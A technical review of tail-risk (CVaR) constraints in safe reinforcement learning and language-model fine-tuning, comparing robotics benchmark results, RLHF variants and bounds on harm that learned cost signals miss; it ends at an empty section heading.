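The results were much better on four locomotion tasks, in which a simulated robot earns reward for running and incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming used OQ-SAC, their adaptation of ORAC. Its critics predict 16 quantiles of future cost, and training penalises the average of the top four. They repeated training from different random seeds and required the worst tenth of test episodes to stay within the cost budget of 25 for every seed.

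OQ-SAC met this standard on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, with worst-tenth averages of 0, 1.0 and 0.9. On Walker2d it passed on four of five seeds and narrowly failed on the fifth, at 28.3. It failed on all four navigation tasks, where the worst tenth averaged between 204 and 468 and reward never exceeded 5.

The tail measure does not explain the success in locomotion. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced the average of the top four quantiles with the average of all 16, the ordinary mean cost, the policies were still safe on every seed of the two tasks they tested. Cost in the worst tenth averaged 0 on HalfCheetah and 0.5 on Hopper, and reward on Hopper was 1,246, compared with 877 for the full method. The policies were also safe on both tasks when Tetteh and Fleming kept the tail measure and removed the optimistic exploration, but they did not remove both at once.

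Ordinary expected-cost training could also meet the tail constraint when given a smaller budget. SAC-Lagrangian met it on HalfCheetah with a training budget of 10 and on Hopper with a budget of 5, though each result comes from one seed. A version of WCSAC that penalised the worst tenth of predicted costs failed on both Hopper and Walker2d, where the worst tenth of actual episodes had average costs of 180 and 34 respectively.

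All versions of OQ-SAC use a fixed multiplier, which Tetteh and Fleming set separately for each task. The training itself therefore doesn't use the budget, which serves only to test the policies afterwards. In these experiments, a well-chosen penalty on either mean or tail cost produced policies that met a tail constraint, while several methods that explicitly enforced a budget did not.

### Safe episodes that also earn reward

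Tetteh and Fleming propose that a tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both within budget and high in reward. In this test, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all of its HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of its Walker2d episodes, with median rewards above 2,900 on both. On PointGoal2, the episodes within budget earned almost no reward. On PointButton1, only 7% of all episodes were both within budget and high in reward.

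This pattern fits all eight tasks, but part of it follows from the definition of the constraint. The constraint requires P(C > d) ≤ α, so any policy that passes at α = 0.1 stays within budget in at least 90% of its episodes. If its average reward is also high, most of that reward will normally come from safe episodes. The proposal would be more informative if the frequency of such episodes in a failing policy predicted whether further training could fix it, but Tetteh and Fleming did not test this.

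A policy can stay within budget in most episodes and still fail a tail-risk constraint. Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, using one seed for each setting. With one hazard, 90% of episodes were within budget and reward was 27.9, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 40.9. With two hazards, 94% were within budget, but the worst tenth averaged 116.2, so the six unsafe episodes must have averaged at least 177. The average for the worst tenth rose to 177 with eight hazards and 397 with sixteen, although the two-hazard policy did not fit this trend and earned no reward. None of the policies met the constraint.

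Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of task type from that of cost structure. At least one method controlled the tail on every locomotion task, where the robot can avoid cost by running more slowly, but none did on any navigation task, where it must find a route around hazards. Most results also rest on three seeds, and each tail figure averages only ten episodes.

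### Navigation results from other studies

McCarthy and colleagues obtained much smaller tails in navigation. Their method, ORAC, penalises a critic's CVaR of discounted cost, but they also tested complete episodes, 100 for each of ten seeds. Their versions of the tasks last 400 steps with a cost budget of 10, the same allowance per step as 25 over 1,000. When they trained for the worst quarter of outcomes on PointGoal1, the worst quarter of test episodes had an average cost of 10.0, equal to the budget. Reward was 32.8, compared with 35.1 for SAC-Lagrangian. On PointButton1, the worst quarter had an average cost of 12.7, narrowly over the budget.

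These figures use α = 0.25, which is less demanding than Tetteh and Fleming's 0.1. Since costs are never negative, the worst tenth can average at most 2.5 times as much as the worst quarter. On PointGoal1 that limit is 25, or 2.5 times the budget, which is still well below Tetteh and Fleming's best result of 4.4 times. Training length may explain some of the gap, because McCarthy and colleagues trained for five million steps and Tetteh and Fleming generally for one million. McCarthy and colleagues also changed the simulation's time step, so the tasks are not identical. The average of 10.0 has a standard deviation of 2.9 across seeds, so some seeds exceeded the budget and ORAC would have failed a test that required every seed to be safe.

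ORAC also controlled the tail when managing a building's energy use through random power cuts, a task outside locomotion and navigation. The worst 5% of episodes averaged 703, within the budget of 720, but ORAC's reward was −1,299, compared with −606 for SAC-Lagrangian, which exceeded the budget.

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest navigation results. After five to ten million training steps, its policies had zero cost on Goal, Button, Circle and Push tasks in the last ten evaluation episodes. Their reward was 13.6 on Goal, compared with 21.9 for an unconstrained policy, and 2.6 on Button, compared with 24.3. Ten episodes are too few to measure the tail of rare, high-cost episodes.

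Lee and colleagues also constrain a different quantity, the CVaR of cost across individual time steps. On their navigation tasks each step costs 0 or 1, so this amounts to an expected-cost constraint with a smaller budget, and it does not depend on how violations are spread over episodes. Ignoring discounting, a policy with 10 violations in every episode has the same per-step CVaR as a policy with 100 violations in one episode out of ten and none in the other nine. The worst tenth of episodes averages 10 violations for the first policy and 100 for the second.

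Other papers constrain tail cost in training but report only mean cost. Keswani and colleagues' Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic penalises a critic's CVaR and sets its multiplier from the CVaR of recent episodes, with both CVaRs taken over the worst half of outcomes. Their main results give mean cost over 30 test episodes for each of five seeds. On PointGoal1 the mean was 16.9, within the budget of 25, but the worst tenth of episodes could have averaged as much as 169. In a driving simulator with a much stricter budget of 0.1, none of the methods they tested met the limit even on average.

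*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) constrains an extreme quantile of discounted cost, estimated by fitting a curve to the highest-cost samples. The paper reports "zero constraint violations" during training, but its graphs show only that average cost stays below the limit. Its theoretical guarantee of strict satisfaction also concerns expected cost.

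| Study | Quantity constrained or penalised in training | Quantity reported |
|---|---|---|
| Tetteh and Fleming (OQ-SAC) | critic's CVaR of discounted cost, worst quarter | CVaR of complete episodes, worst tenth |
| McCarthy and colleagues (ORAC, navigation) | critic's CVaR of discounted cost, worst half or quarter | CVaR of complete episodes, worst half and quarter |
| Keswani and colleagues | critic's CVaR and CVaR of recent episodes, worst half | mean cost of complete episodes |
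| Lee and colleagues (navigation) | CVaR of cost across time steps | mean cost of the last ten episodes |
| Gao and colleagues | extreme quantile of discounted cost | mean cost during training |

Comparing methods across these studies is also risky because results for the same algorithm vary widely. On HalfCheetah with a budget of 25, Keswani and colleagues measured a mean cost of 7 for SAC-Lagrangian, while Tetteh and Fleming measured 308. Differences in implementation and tuning can evidently matter more than the choice between a mean and a tail constraint. No other group appears to have published a replication of Tetteh and Fleming's study. A useful replication would train the methods of McCarthy and Lee on the standard 1,000-step tasks for at least five million steps, then measure the worst tenth of complete episodes for every seed.

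## Tail objectives in the fine-tuning of language models

A simulator can count the steps that a robot spends in a hazard, but a language model's response has no comparable built-in measure of harm. Designers therefore train a second model to score responses, and tail methods for language models target the worst of those scores. The methods differ in how they pick out the worst cases and in whether they set a limit for the worst scores or only try to improve them.

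### From human preferences to a cost constraint

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example responses, which gives them the reference policy. They then ask people to choose between pairs of responses to the same prompt, and they train a reward model on the choices. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer response a to response b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the reward model's score and σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy π to maximise:

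E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt and y is the response. The KL divergence measures how much the policy's response probabilities differ from those of the reference policy, and β sets the weight of the penalty on that difference.

With one reward model, a very helpful answer can make up for a harmful one. Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, models helpfulness and harmfulness separately. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a reward model on human judgements of helpfulness and a cost model c on a separate set of judgements of harmfulness. The last stage adds the constraint E[c(x, y)] ≤ d, which is the expected-cost constraint from robotics with a learned cost instead of a counted one.

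Unlike counted costs, learned costs have no meaningful zero unless designers fix one separately, for example with labels that mark responses as safe or unsafe. Comparisons between responses determine only differences in score, so adding 50 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well. Learned costs can also be negative, and Chittepu and colleagues use a budget of −10 when they train with Safe RLHF. The bound P(C ≥ L) ≤ αd/L therefore does not apply, and very safe responses can offset harmful ones, just as credits for careful behaviour can.

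### Pooled, per-prompt and per-token tails

Both the prompt and the response in a language model's episode are random, so "the worst tenth" can mean several things. A *pooled* tail ranks all responses to all prompts together and averages the worst fraction α. A *per-prompt* tail averages the worst fraction α of many possible responses to each prompt, then averages the results over prompts.

Suppose two models each incur a loss of 100 for a harmful response and a loss of zero for any other. Model A always responds harmfully to one prompt in ten and never to the others. Model B has a 10% chance of responding harmfully to each prompt.

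| Model | Mean cost | Pooled CVaR, α = 0.1 | Per-prompt CVaR, α = 0.1, averaged over prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always harmful on a tenth of prompts | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| B: harmful a tenth of the time on all prompts | 10 | 100 | 100 |

For model A, the per-prompt measure is no better than the mean, because it is based on the worst outcomes for each prompt and model A's outcome doesn't vary for a given prompt. When the results are averaged over prompts, the 90% of prompts that are safe offset the dangerous ones.

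The per-prompt figure never exceeds the pooled one. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR minimises over a threshold η, and the pooled version must use one η for all prompts, while the per-prompt version can use the best η for each. A budget on the pooled tail is therefore stricter, but the pooled tail does not distinguish model A from model B, which need different repairs.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) present a method that lets users choose α when they run the model. They define the tail separately for each prompt and attribute the same definition to an earlier method, risk-averse RLHF, but that method's algorithm ranks a batch pooled across prompts.

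A *per-token* tail applies the risk measure to each choice of the next token. This can be far more cautious than a tail over whole responses. Suppose a response is harmful, with a loss of 100, only if the model makes a bad choice at two tokens in a row, each with probability 0.1. Harm then occurs in 1% of responses, and the CVaR over whole responses at α = 0.1 is 10. If CVaR is applied token by token, its value after a bad first choice is 100, because the worst tenth of second choices all lead to harm. The worst tenth of first choices are the bad ones, so the overall value is also 100. If harm required ten bad choices in a row, the value would still be 100, although the model would produce the harmful response only once in ten billion attempts.

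### Risk-averse RLHF

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) train on the pooled tail. Their tail objective is to raise the average score of the worst fraction α of responses, but no constraint sets an acceptable level for that average. The method needs only one learned scorer, which they count as an advantage over Safe RLHF.

The algorithm changes which responses each update learns from:

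1. In each round, the model writes one response to each of 128 prompts, and the reward model scores them.
2. For the first 30 rounds, training uses all 128 responses.
3. After that, training drops the highest-scoring responses, and the number it drops grows at a constant rate.
4. For the last 5% of rounds, training uses only the lowest-scoring fraction α.

On a task with 194 rounds and α = 0.4, this schedule leaves 94 responses in round 100 and 52 from round 185 onwards, so the model trains on the intended tail for only about ten rounds. A model that learns only from its failures sees few examples of a good response to a difficult prompt. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore begin with a model already fine-tuned on positive text and start the schedule gradually so that the model learns from successes first.

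The experiments cover three text completion tasks. In one, the model must continue the opening of a film review with positive sentiment. In the other two, it must continue Wikipedia discussion comments or web text without toxicity. The table compares ordinary and risk-averse RLHF on the hardest prompts. Higher scores and lower perplexity are better. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts a fixed set of positive reviews.

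| Task and model | Measure | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | sentiment | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | perplexity | 44.3 | 47.4 |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | non-toxicity | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Web text, GPT-2 | non-toxicity | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | sentiment | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | perplexity | 22.1 | 23.0 |

The GPT-2 model is small, with 117 million parameters, and its results are averages over three training seeds. The toxicity gains are several times larger than the variation between seeds. The sentiment gain of 0.72 is less certain, because the standard deviations are 0.37 for ordinary RLHF and 0.51 for the risk-averse version. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, but its result comes from one seed, and a 24-hour compute limit restricted training to 70% of the data.

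Lowering α improved sentiment but made the text somewhat less fluent. Over 5,000 test samples, lowering α from 0.4 to 0.3 raised the average sentiment score from 1.57 to 1.74 and perplexity from 46.3 to 47.5. Lowering α further to 0.2 raised the sentiment score only to 1.76, while perplexity rose to 48.6.

Risk-averse RLHF beat ordinary RLHF over all prompts, by 0.23 on the GPT-J task and 0.29 on web text, compared with 0.40 and 0.39 on the hard prompts. The higher average is surprising because ordinary RLHF optimizes the average directly, while a smaller α concentrates training on the worst responses and should normally lower the average. Either ordinary training still had room to improve, or the risk-averse version moved further from its reference policy, which would fit its higher perplexity. In both cases, part of the improvement on hard prompts comes from stronger optimization on all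 prompts, and a longer or less constrained run of ordinary RLHF might have produced some of it.

The tail is also defined differently in these results than in training. Training selects the lowest-scoring responses, while the evaluation selects the lowest-scoring prompts, such as review openings with a sentiment score of −2.5 or less, and averages the scores of the model's responses to them. A model could do well on that average and still respond terribly once in a hundred attempts. The average also excludes any terrible response to a harmless prompt. For toxicity, the cutoff is a prompt score of +5, which may not be very extreme, since untrained GPT-2 averaged 3.58 over all the web-text prompts.

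The appendix also shows that the same classifiers supplied both the reward and the evaluation scores, with a publicly available sentiment classifier used for film reviews and a toxicity classifier for Wikipedia comments. The results therefore show that the method raises the scores it trains on, but not whether people would find the text less harmful.

In one of the printed examples, for instance, the prompt is a review that describes a television film as horrendous, cheap and boring. The model trained with risk-averse RLHF continues by calling it a good comedy with good acting. This raises the classifier's score from −2.92 to 0.29, but the review now contradicts itself. Chaudhary and colleagues did check whether the model was raising the score in the crudest way, by repeating a word like "great", and found that responses stayed as long and about as varied as before. The task also has little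 to do with harm, since a scathing film review doesn't injure anyone.

### Risk measured token by token

In *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) start from a real constraint, which requires the risk-adjusted cost of the whole response to stay within a budget d. They calculate this cost backwards through the response, applying a risk measure such as CVaR at each token to the cost that may follow. They prove that an idealised algorithm keeps the policy within the budget at every update, and they note that measuring risk at each step is more conservative than measuring it once for the whole response.

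The algorithm that they train is quite different. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Training first uses pairs that people judged for helpfulness, which gives a policy π_r. It then uses pairs that people judged for harmlessness, and adds a risk term to the loss:

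Σ over tokens t of Φ( log [π_r(z | s_t) / π(z | s_t)] )

Here s_t is the text so far, z is a possible next token drawn from π_r, π is the policy in training, and Φ is the risk measure. If Φ were the ordinary mean, each term in the sum would be the KL divergence between the two policies at that token. With CVaR, each term depends on extreme changes in probability instead of the average change.

The tail in this loss is therefore a tail of probability changes. Zhang and colleagues connect these changes to harm by deriving that the log ratio for the optimal policy matches the risk-adjusted cost, up to a scale and a constant. That connection holds at the solution of the constrained problem. During training, a large change in a token's probability may have nothing to do with harm, and only the preference labels provide information about harm. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization* (2025),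 a forerunner of this method, used the same kind of risk measure explicitly to limit drift from the reference model.

In practice, training also never compares a measured tail cost with the budget d. Zhang and colleagues say that cost estimates from sampled text are too noisy to adjust a multiplier reliably during training. They instead fix the multiplier at a deliberately high value, then average the resulting model's weights with those of the helpfulness model. How cautious the final model is depends on the proportions of this mixture.

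In the main evaluation, the language model DeepSeek-R1 judged responses to 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and to 83 provocative prompts for harmlessness. This judge is at least separate from the training signal. The most useful comparison is with SACPO, which uses the same two steps without a risk measure. The appendix gives Elo ratings calculated from pairwise comparisons.

| Safest version of each method | Harmlessness rating | Helpfulness rating |
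|---|---|---|
| SACPO, no risk measure | about 1,470 | about 1,190 |
| Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment | about 1,440 | about 1,310 |

The safest model was trained without a risk measure. The risk-aware method did better on helpfulness and harmlessness combined, because it was much more helpful and nearly as harmless. That result is worthwhile, but it concerns the typical response.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that their method suppresses rare, severe harms, citing harmlessness scores that vary less within each category of provocative prompt. The test has 83 prompts, about ten in each of eight categories. If a model gave a severely harmful response once in 1,000 attempts, a test with one response per prompt would include no such response about 92% of the time.

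A second evaluation used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the base model and tested it on R-Judge, a set of 569 recorded interactions that measures whether a model identifies safety risks. *Recall* is the share of unsafe cases that the model classifies as unsafe, and *specificity* is the share of safe cases that it classifies as safe.

| Training method | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.0% | 39.7% |
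| SACPO | 83.0% | 22.9% |
| Risk-aware, with CVaR | 81.0% | 49.1% |
| Risk-aware, with entropic risk | 91.0% | 30.8% |

Entropic risk is an alternative to CVaR that weights costs exponentially. The CVaR version had the best overall score, narrowly ahead of the entropic one, because it raised far fewer false alarms than SACPO. But it missed slightly more unsafe cases than SACPO and about twice as many as the entropic version, and missed cases matter most if the aim is to avoid catastrophes. These results also measure how well the models recognise danger in a transcript, which is a different skill from not producing harmful text.

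### Comparing whole cost distributions

Chittepu and colleagues return to the learned cost itself. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), compares the policy's costs with the reference policy's costs at every quantile. Ideally the new policy would cost no more than the reference at any quantile, a relation known as first-order stochastic dominance. Because this is hard to enforce exactly, RAD requires a minimum amount of improvement:

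∫ w(u) (Q_ref(u) − Q(u))₊ du ≥ κ, with u running from 0 to 1

Q(u) is the new policy's cost at quantile u, Q_ref(u) is the reference policy's, and w is a weighting of the quantiles that the designers choose. To focus on CVaR at α = 0.1, designers give a weight of 10 to the highest tenth of quantiles and zero to the rest. The tail is drawn from the costs of all prompts together.

The subscript plus sign replaces negative numbers with zero, so a quantile where the new policy has a lower cost counts towards κ, and a quantile where it has a higher cost subtracts nothing. Large reductions in cost at some quantiles can therefore satisfy the constraint even if cost rises at others.

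Suppose the worst tenth of the reference policy's responses have a cost of 50 in nine cases out of ten and 60 in the tenth. Training produces a policy with a cost of 30 in the nine cases and 1,060 in the tenth. With CVaR weights, the nine improved cases contribute 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the worst case contributes zero. The total of 18 exceeds κ = 10, so the new policy passes, but its CVaR has risen from 51 to 133. A plain tail constraint with a budget of 41, which requires the same improvement of 10, would reject it.

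The theorem in the paper accounts for this. With R for the weighted total of all the increases, it states:

CVaR(new) ≤ CVaR(reference) − κ + R

The promised improvement of κ follows only if R is zero, that is, if the new policy is no worse at any quantile that carries weight. In the example, R is 100. Chittepu and colleagues say R typically approaches zero as training converges. This may well happen, because a model that learns to refuse harmful requests will often improve at many quantiles together. But the constraint puts little pressure on quantiles where the new policy is already worse than the reference. The constraint could easily subtract the increases as well as count the decreases, which would make it an ordinary CVaR constraint with a budget of CVaR(reference) − κ.

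The requirement is also relative. A policy that improves by 10 on a very harmful reference policy satisfies it, whatever tail cost remains.

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, using the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as the reference. They trained versions with seven weightings, three seeds each, and compared them with Safe RLHF using the same reward and cost models. They also used the cost model from training to classify test responses as safe or unsafe. By that measure, 55% of the SFT model's responses were safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 97% for RAD with CVaR weights.

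On the recorded costs, the CVaR version had a lower tail cost than Safe RLHF but a higher mean cost, probably because Safe RLHF also rewards making safe responses even safer. Lowering a response's cost from −20 to −60 reduces the mean but prevents no harm, and CVaR gives that change no weight. This is the clearest evidence among these studies that training on the tail changes the recorded tail of a language model and not just its average. The CVaR version was somewhat less helpful, as the reward model more often scored Safe RLHF's responses higher. The result also depends on the weighting. A version that targeted a single high quantile produced only 88% safe responses and varied widely between seeds.

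A second test used HarmBench, a collection of prompts designed to draw out harmful responses. Training did not use these prompts, and a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which of two responses was less harmful.

| Comparison on HarmBench | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF against SFT | 68.1% | 20.4% | 11.5% |
| RAD with CVaR weights against SFT | 72.9% | 15.7% | 11.4% |
| RAD with CVaR weights against Safe RLHF | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
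| RAD with power weights against Safe RLHF | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
| RAD with equal weights against Safe RLHF | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |

Both safety methods beat the SFT model by a wide margin, so safety training clearly carried over to new prompts. The additional benefit of focusing on the tail is much less certain. The CVaR version's win rate against Safe RLHF was 3.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate, but the two rates had standard deviations of 7.8 and 6.6 points across seeds. Power weighting, which puts steadily more weight on higher costs without dropping the lower ones, gave a clearer advantage of 9.7 points with much less variation. This suggests that some emphasis on high costs helps, but not that CVaR's sharp cutoff is the best way to add it.

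A win rate also doesn't measure severity. Losing a comparison because an answer is slightly less polite counts the same as losing because it gives working instructions for a weapon. A test of the tail would need a judge to score how harmful each response is, and would then average the scores of the most harmful responses.

### Quantile targets and the weakest objective

*Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces Quantile-Guided Alignment, a method that lets designers specify the improvement they want at particular quantiles of the reward. A designer might ask for a higher score at the fifth percentile, or set separate targets for several kinds of reward. The method modifies the reward so that training enforces these targets. In tests on conversation and code generation, it improved quality at the chosen quantiles while maintaining overall performance.

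A target of this kind is a constraint, but like a limit on value at risk (VaR), it does not restrict how bad the responses beyond it can be. Designers can add a target at the first percentile, but the responses beyond that target would still be unrestricted. Neither target would have any effect on a catastrophe that occurs once in 10,000 responses.

*RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) addresses a different kind of averaging, which occurs when a model is trained with several reward signals at once, such as accuracy, completeness and correct formatting. Standard methods average these signals for each response, so a high score on one can cancel a failure on another. RVPO replaces the average with a soft minimum, which gives more weight to the signals on which the response scores worst. For small differences between the signals, this is roughly the average minus a penalty for their variance.

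Suppose one response scores +2 for accuracy and −2 for safety, and another scores zero for both. Their averages are equal, but RVPO with a risk coefficient of 1 gives the first −1.32 and the second zero, so training favours the balanced response.

This makes it harder to trade safety for helpfulness within a response. Unlike a tail measure, it does not single out the worst responses among many. A response that scores equally badly on every signal has no variance, so it incurs no extra penalty. RVPO also sets no budget. It standardises each signal within a group of responses to the same prompt, so a dangerous response can score well if the others in its group are more dangerous.

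The two ideas could be useful together, because a single score that combines helpfulness with safety can hide the responses that a tail method is meant to find. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, RVPO reached an average score of 0.254 with a 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.207 for a method that averages the same signals. The gap was larger at the end of training, when RVPO still scored 0.217 but the averaging method had fallen to 0.042. Montero and colleagues warn that the soft minimum can amplify noise, because it does not distinguish a low score caused by a bad response from one caused by an unreliable scorer.

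### Who judges the tail

Tail methods are also vulnerable to scoring errors. Training on the responses with the worst scores selects both the most harmful responses and those the scorer has misjudged most badly. At α = 0.1, a scoring error in the tail affects the tail average ten times as much as it would affect the overall mean.

| Method | Worst cases of what | Judge of the reported results | Budget or target |
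|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | none, constrains the mean | in the comparison with RAD, training cost model and GPT-4o-mini | budget for mean cost |
| Risk-averse RLHF | scores of all responses in a batch | for two of three tasks, the classifier used in training | none |
| Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment | changes in token probabilities | DeepSeek-R1, and a test of risk awareness | in theory only |
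| RAD with CVaR weights | costs of all responses, relative to a reference | training cost model, and GPT-4o-mini | minimum improvement |
| Quantile-Guided Alignment | rewards at chosen quantiles | quality on conversation and code tasks | improvement at each quantile |
| RVPO | objectives within one response | HealthBench criteria | none |

The table's third column shows a limit on what these experiments can establish. Chittepu and colleagues measured the tail of a cost distribution with the same cost model they used in training. When they or Zhang and colleagues used a separate judge, they reported preferences or typical scores rather than the tail. A stronger experiment would draw many responses to each prompt, have a separate judge score the severity of harm in each one, and compare the average score of the worst 1% across equally helpful methods.

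*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) trained a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for a response instead of one number. Reinforcement learning can then penalise responses whose score might be very low, and the resulting models produced fewer extremely negative responses. The tail here is the low end of the possible scores for a single response, so the penalty is useful when the predicted distribution indicates that the reward model may be wrong, but offers no protection when the reward model is confidently wrong.

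Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, leave the language model's training unchanged and calibrate its outputs afterwards to try to control the tail of human-rated harm. Machine scores help to sort the responses, but using human ratings as the standard brings the measured harm closer to the actual harm, as far as the raters can recognise it.

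## Harm that the cost signal does not record

A tail constraint limits the recorded cost C, but designers want it to limit the actual harm H. How well it limits H depends on how closely C and H agree in the worst episodes. Designers can first examine this agreement for a fixed policy, then account for training, which tends to widen any gap between C and H.

### Four faults in a cost signal

A cost signal may omit some kinds of harm entirely. The Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks that Tetteh and Fleming used assign a cost only to certain types of violation, so any other harm adds no cost. The locomotion tasks assign a cost only for exceeding a speed limit. The limit applies to forward velocity on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, so a robot that ran backwards at high speed would incur no cost. On Ant, it applies to speed in any horizontal direction, but a robot that trampled something while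 below the limit would still incur no cost.

The cost can also stay the same as the harm grows. Each step above the speed limit adds 1 to the cost, whether the robot exceeds the limit by 1% or moves at ten times the limit. Spending 20 steps at either speed gives a total cost of 20, which is within the budget of 25, but the robot would have about a hundred times as much kinetic energy in a collision at the higher speed.

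Learned harmfulness scores also lose information about severity, though less obviously. Chittepu and colleagues apply their constraint to the scores of a cost model trained on comparisons between responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores depends only on how consistently people pick one response as the more harmful. If 99% of them agree, the gap is ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, whether they are comparing a rude answer with a polite one or instructions for a weapon with a rude answer.

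Sometimes a cost model gives the less harmful of two outputs the higher score. It might give a crude insult an 8 and polite, working instructions for making a poison a 2. Context can also make the ranking wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.85 could be very toxic in a workplace conversation but acceptable in historical research.

A cost signal that ranks episodes in the wrong order does more damage than one that only distorts the scale. If C always rises when H rises, the episodes with the highest recorded cost are also the most harmful, so designers who read them will find the real failures even if the average cost means little. If the order is wrong, the worst-scoring tenth may consist of insults, while the poison instructions are among the responses that nobody checks.

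Adding up costs can rank episodes wrongly even when designers have scored every step sensibly. Suppose brushing against furniture costs 1 and breaking a bystander's arm costs 100. An episode with 101 brushes then counts as worse than one with a broken arm. If the designers think no amount of scuffed furniture is as bad as an injury, they have to set the injury's cost above the highest total that brushes could reach, which is 1,000 in an episode of 1,000 steps with one brush per step. The Safety-Gymnasium tasks give every violation a weight of 1.

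### How far actual harm can exceed recorded cost

Suppose H and C use the same scale. If C overstates the harm in some episodes, the constraint is stricter than the designers intended, but no harm goes unrecorded in those episodes. The danger comes from under-recorded harm, (H − C)₊, the amount by which H exceeds C, or zero if it does not.

In the most favourable case, H ≤ C + ε in every episode. Raising every cost by ε raises the average of the worst α by exactly ε, so:

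CVaR_α(H) ≤ CVaR_α(C) + ε ≤ d + ε

This bound is the same at every risk level. But it requires a promise about every single episode, which designers can seldom make about a sensor and almost never about a learned model. More often they have an estimate of the average error. Suppose they know that E[(H − C)₊] ≤ ε. Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimisation formula for CVaR then gives a weaker bound:

1. Let η be the value at risk (VaR) of C, so that CVaR_α(C) = η + E[(C − η)₊]/α.
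2. In any episode, the harm above η is at most the recorded cost above η plus the under-recorded harm: (H − η)₊ ≤ (C − η)₊ + (H − C)₊.
3. CVaR_α(H) is the minimum over all thresholds, so it cannot exceed the value at this particular one, η + E[(H − η)₊]/α.
4. Combining the steps gives:

CVaR_α(H) ≤ CVaR_α(C) + ε/α ≤ d + ε/α

The error is divided by α because all of it may fall in the worst fraction α of episodes. With ε = 0.5, the actual tail cost can exceed the budget by 5 at α = 0.1 and by 50 at α = 0.01.

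A single policy can reach both limits. Suppose every episode has a recorded cost of 25, which matches the actual harm in 99% of episodes, but the actual harm in the other 1% is 75. The average error is 0.5. Actual harm averages 75 over the worst 1% of episodes and 30 over the worst 10%, while the recorded CVaR is 25 at every risk level.

| Risk level α | Highest actual CVaR if ε = 0.5 and d = 25 | Average error that limits the excess to 5 |
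|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary mean) | 25.5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 75 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 525 | 0.005 |

If designers make α ten times smaller to focus on catastrophes, the cost signal's average error must also be ten times smaller to keep the same guarantee.

The average must include only under-recorded harm, because over-recording in some episodes can cancel out under-recording in others. Suppose the recorded cost C is always 1, while the actual harm H is 0 in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and 1,000 in the other. The average difference between H and C is zero, so the cost signal looks unbiased, but at α = 0.01 the recorded CVaR is 1 and the actual CVaR is 100.

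Errors in the cost signal also weaken an expected-cost constraint. If harm is never negative, limiting the mean of C to d guarantees only that CVaR_α(H) ≤ (d + ε)/α. With d = 25, ε = 0.5 and α = 0.01, this bound is 2,550, compared with 75 for the tail constraint, so the tail constraint is much better when the signal records most of the harm. But it reduces only the part of the bound that comes from d, and the error contributes ε/α in both cases. If ε is as large as d, the bound is 5,000 for the expected-cost constraint and 2,525 for the tail constraint, and neither gives much protection.

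### Labels for rare episodes

The two bounds are special cases of a more general one. The CVaR of H can exceed the CVaR of C by at most the CVaR of the under-recorded harm. Designers therefore need to know how much harm the cost signal misses in the cases where it misses the most. But the usual measures of a learned model's quality, such as accuracy on a test set or correlation with human judgement, mostly reflect ordinary cases.

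To check the errors, people have to label episodes, and few of the labelled episodes will be extreme. In a random sample of 10,000 episodes, about 100 will belong to the worst hundredth. Only two or three will be catastrophes, at the rate of 250 per million episodes used earlier.

Labelling more of the episodes with high recorded costs can correct the top of the cost scale with little effort. It does not help with harm that the signal misses, because episodes with such harm have low recorded costs, just as harmless episodes do. To find them, designers must search the episodes with low recorded costs, which are the majority, either at random or using independent evidence about where to look.

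Searching for missed catastrophes at random requires labeling many episodes. Suppose the only serious error is a missed catastrophe with a harm of 10,000. To keep ε at or below 0.5, at most one episode in 20,000 can contain such an error. Designers would have to label about 60,000 random episodes without finding one to be 95% confident of this. An ε of 0.5 limits the excess to 5 at α = 0.1. Keeping the same limit at α = 0.01 would take about 600,000 episodes. Deliberately provoking failures finds examples faster, but it does not show how often they occur in ordinary use.

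### A false tip to the police

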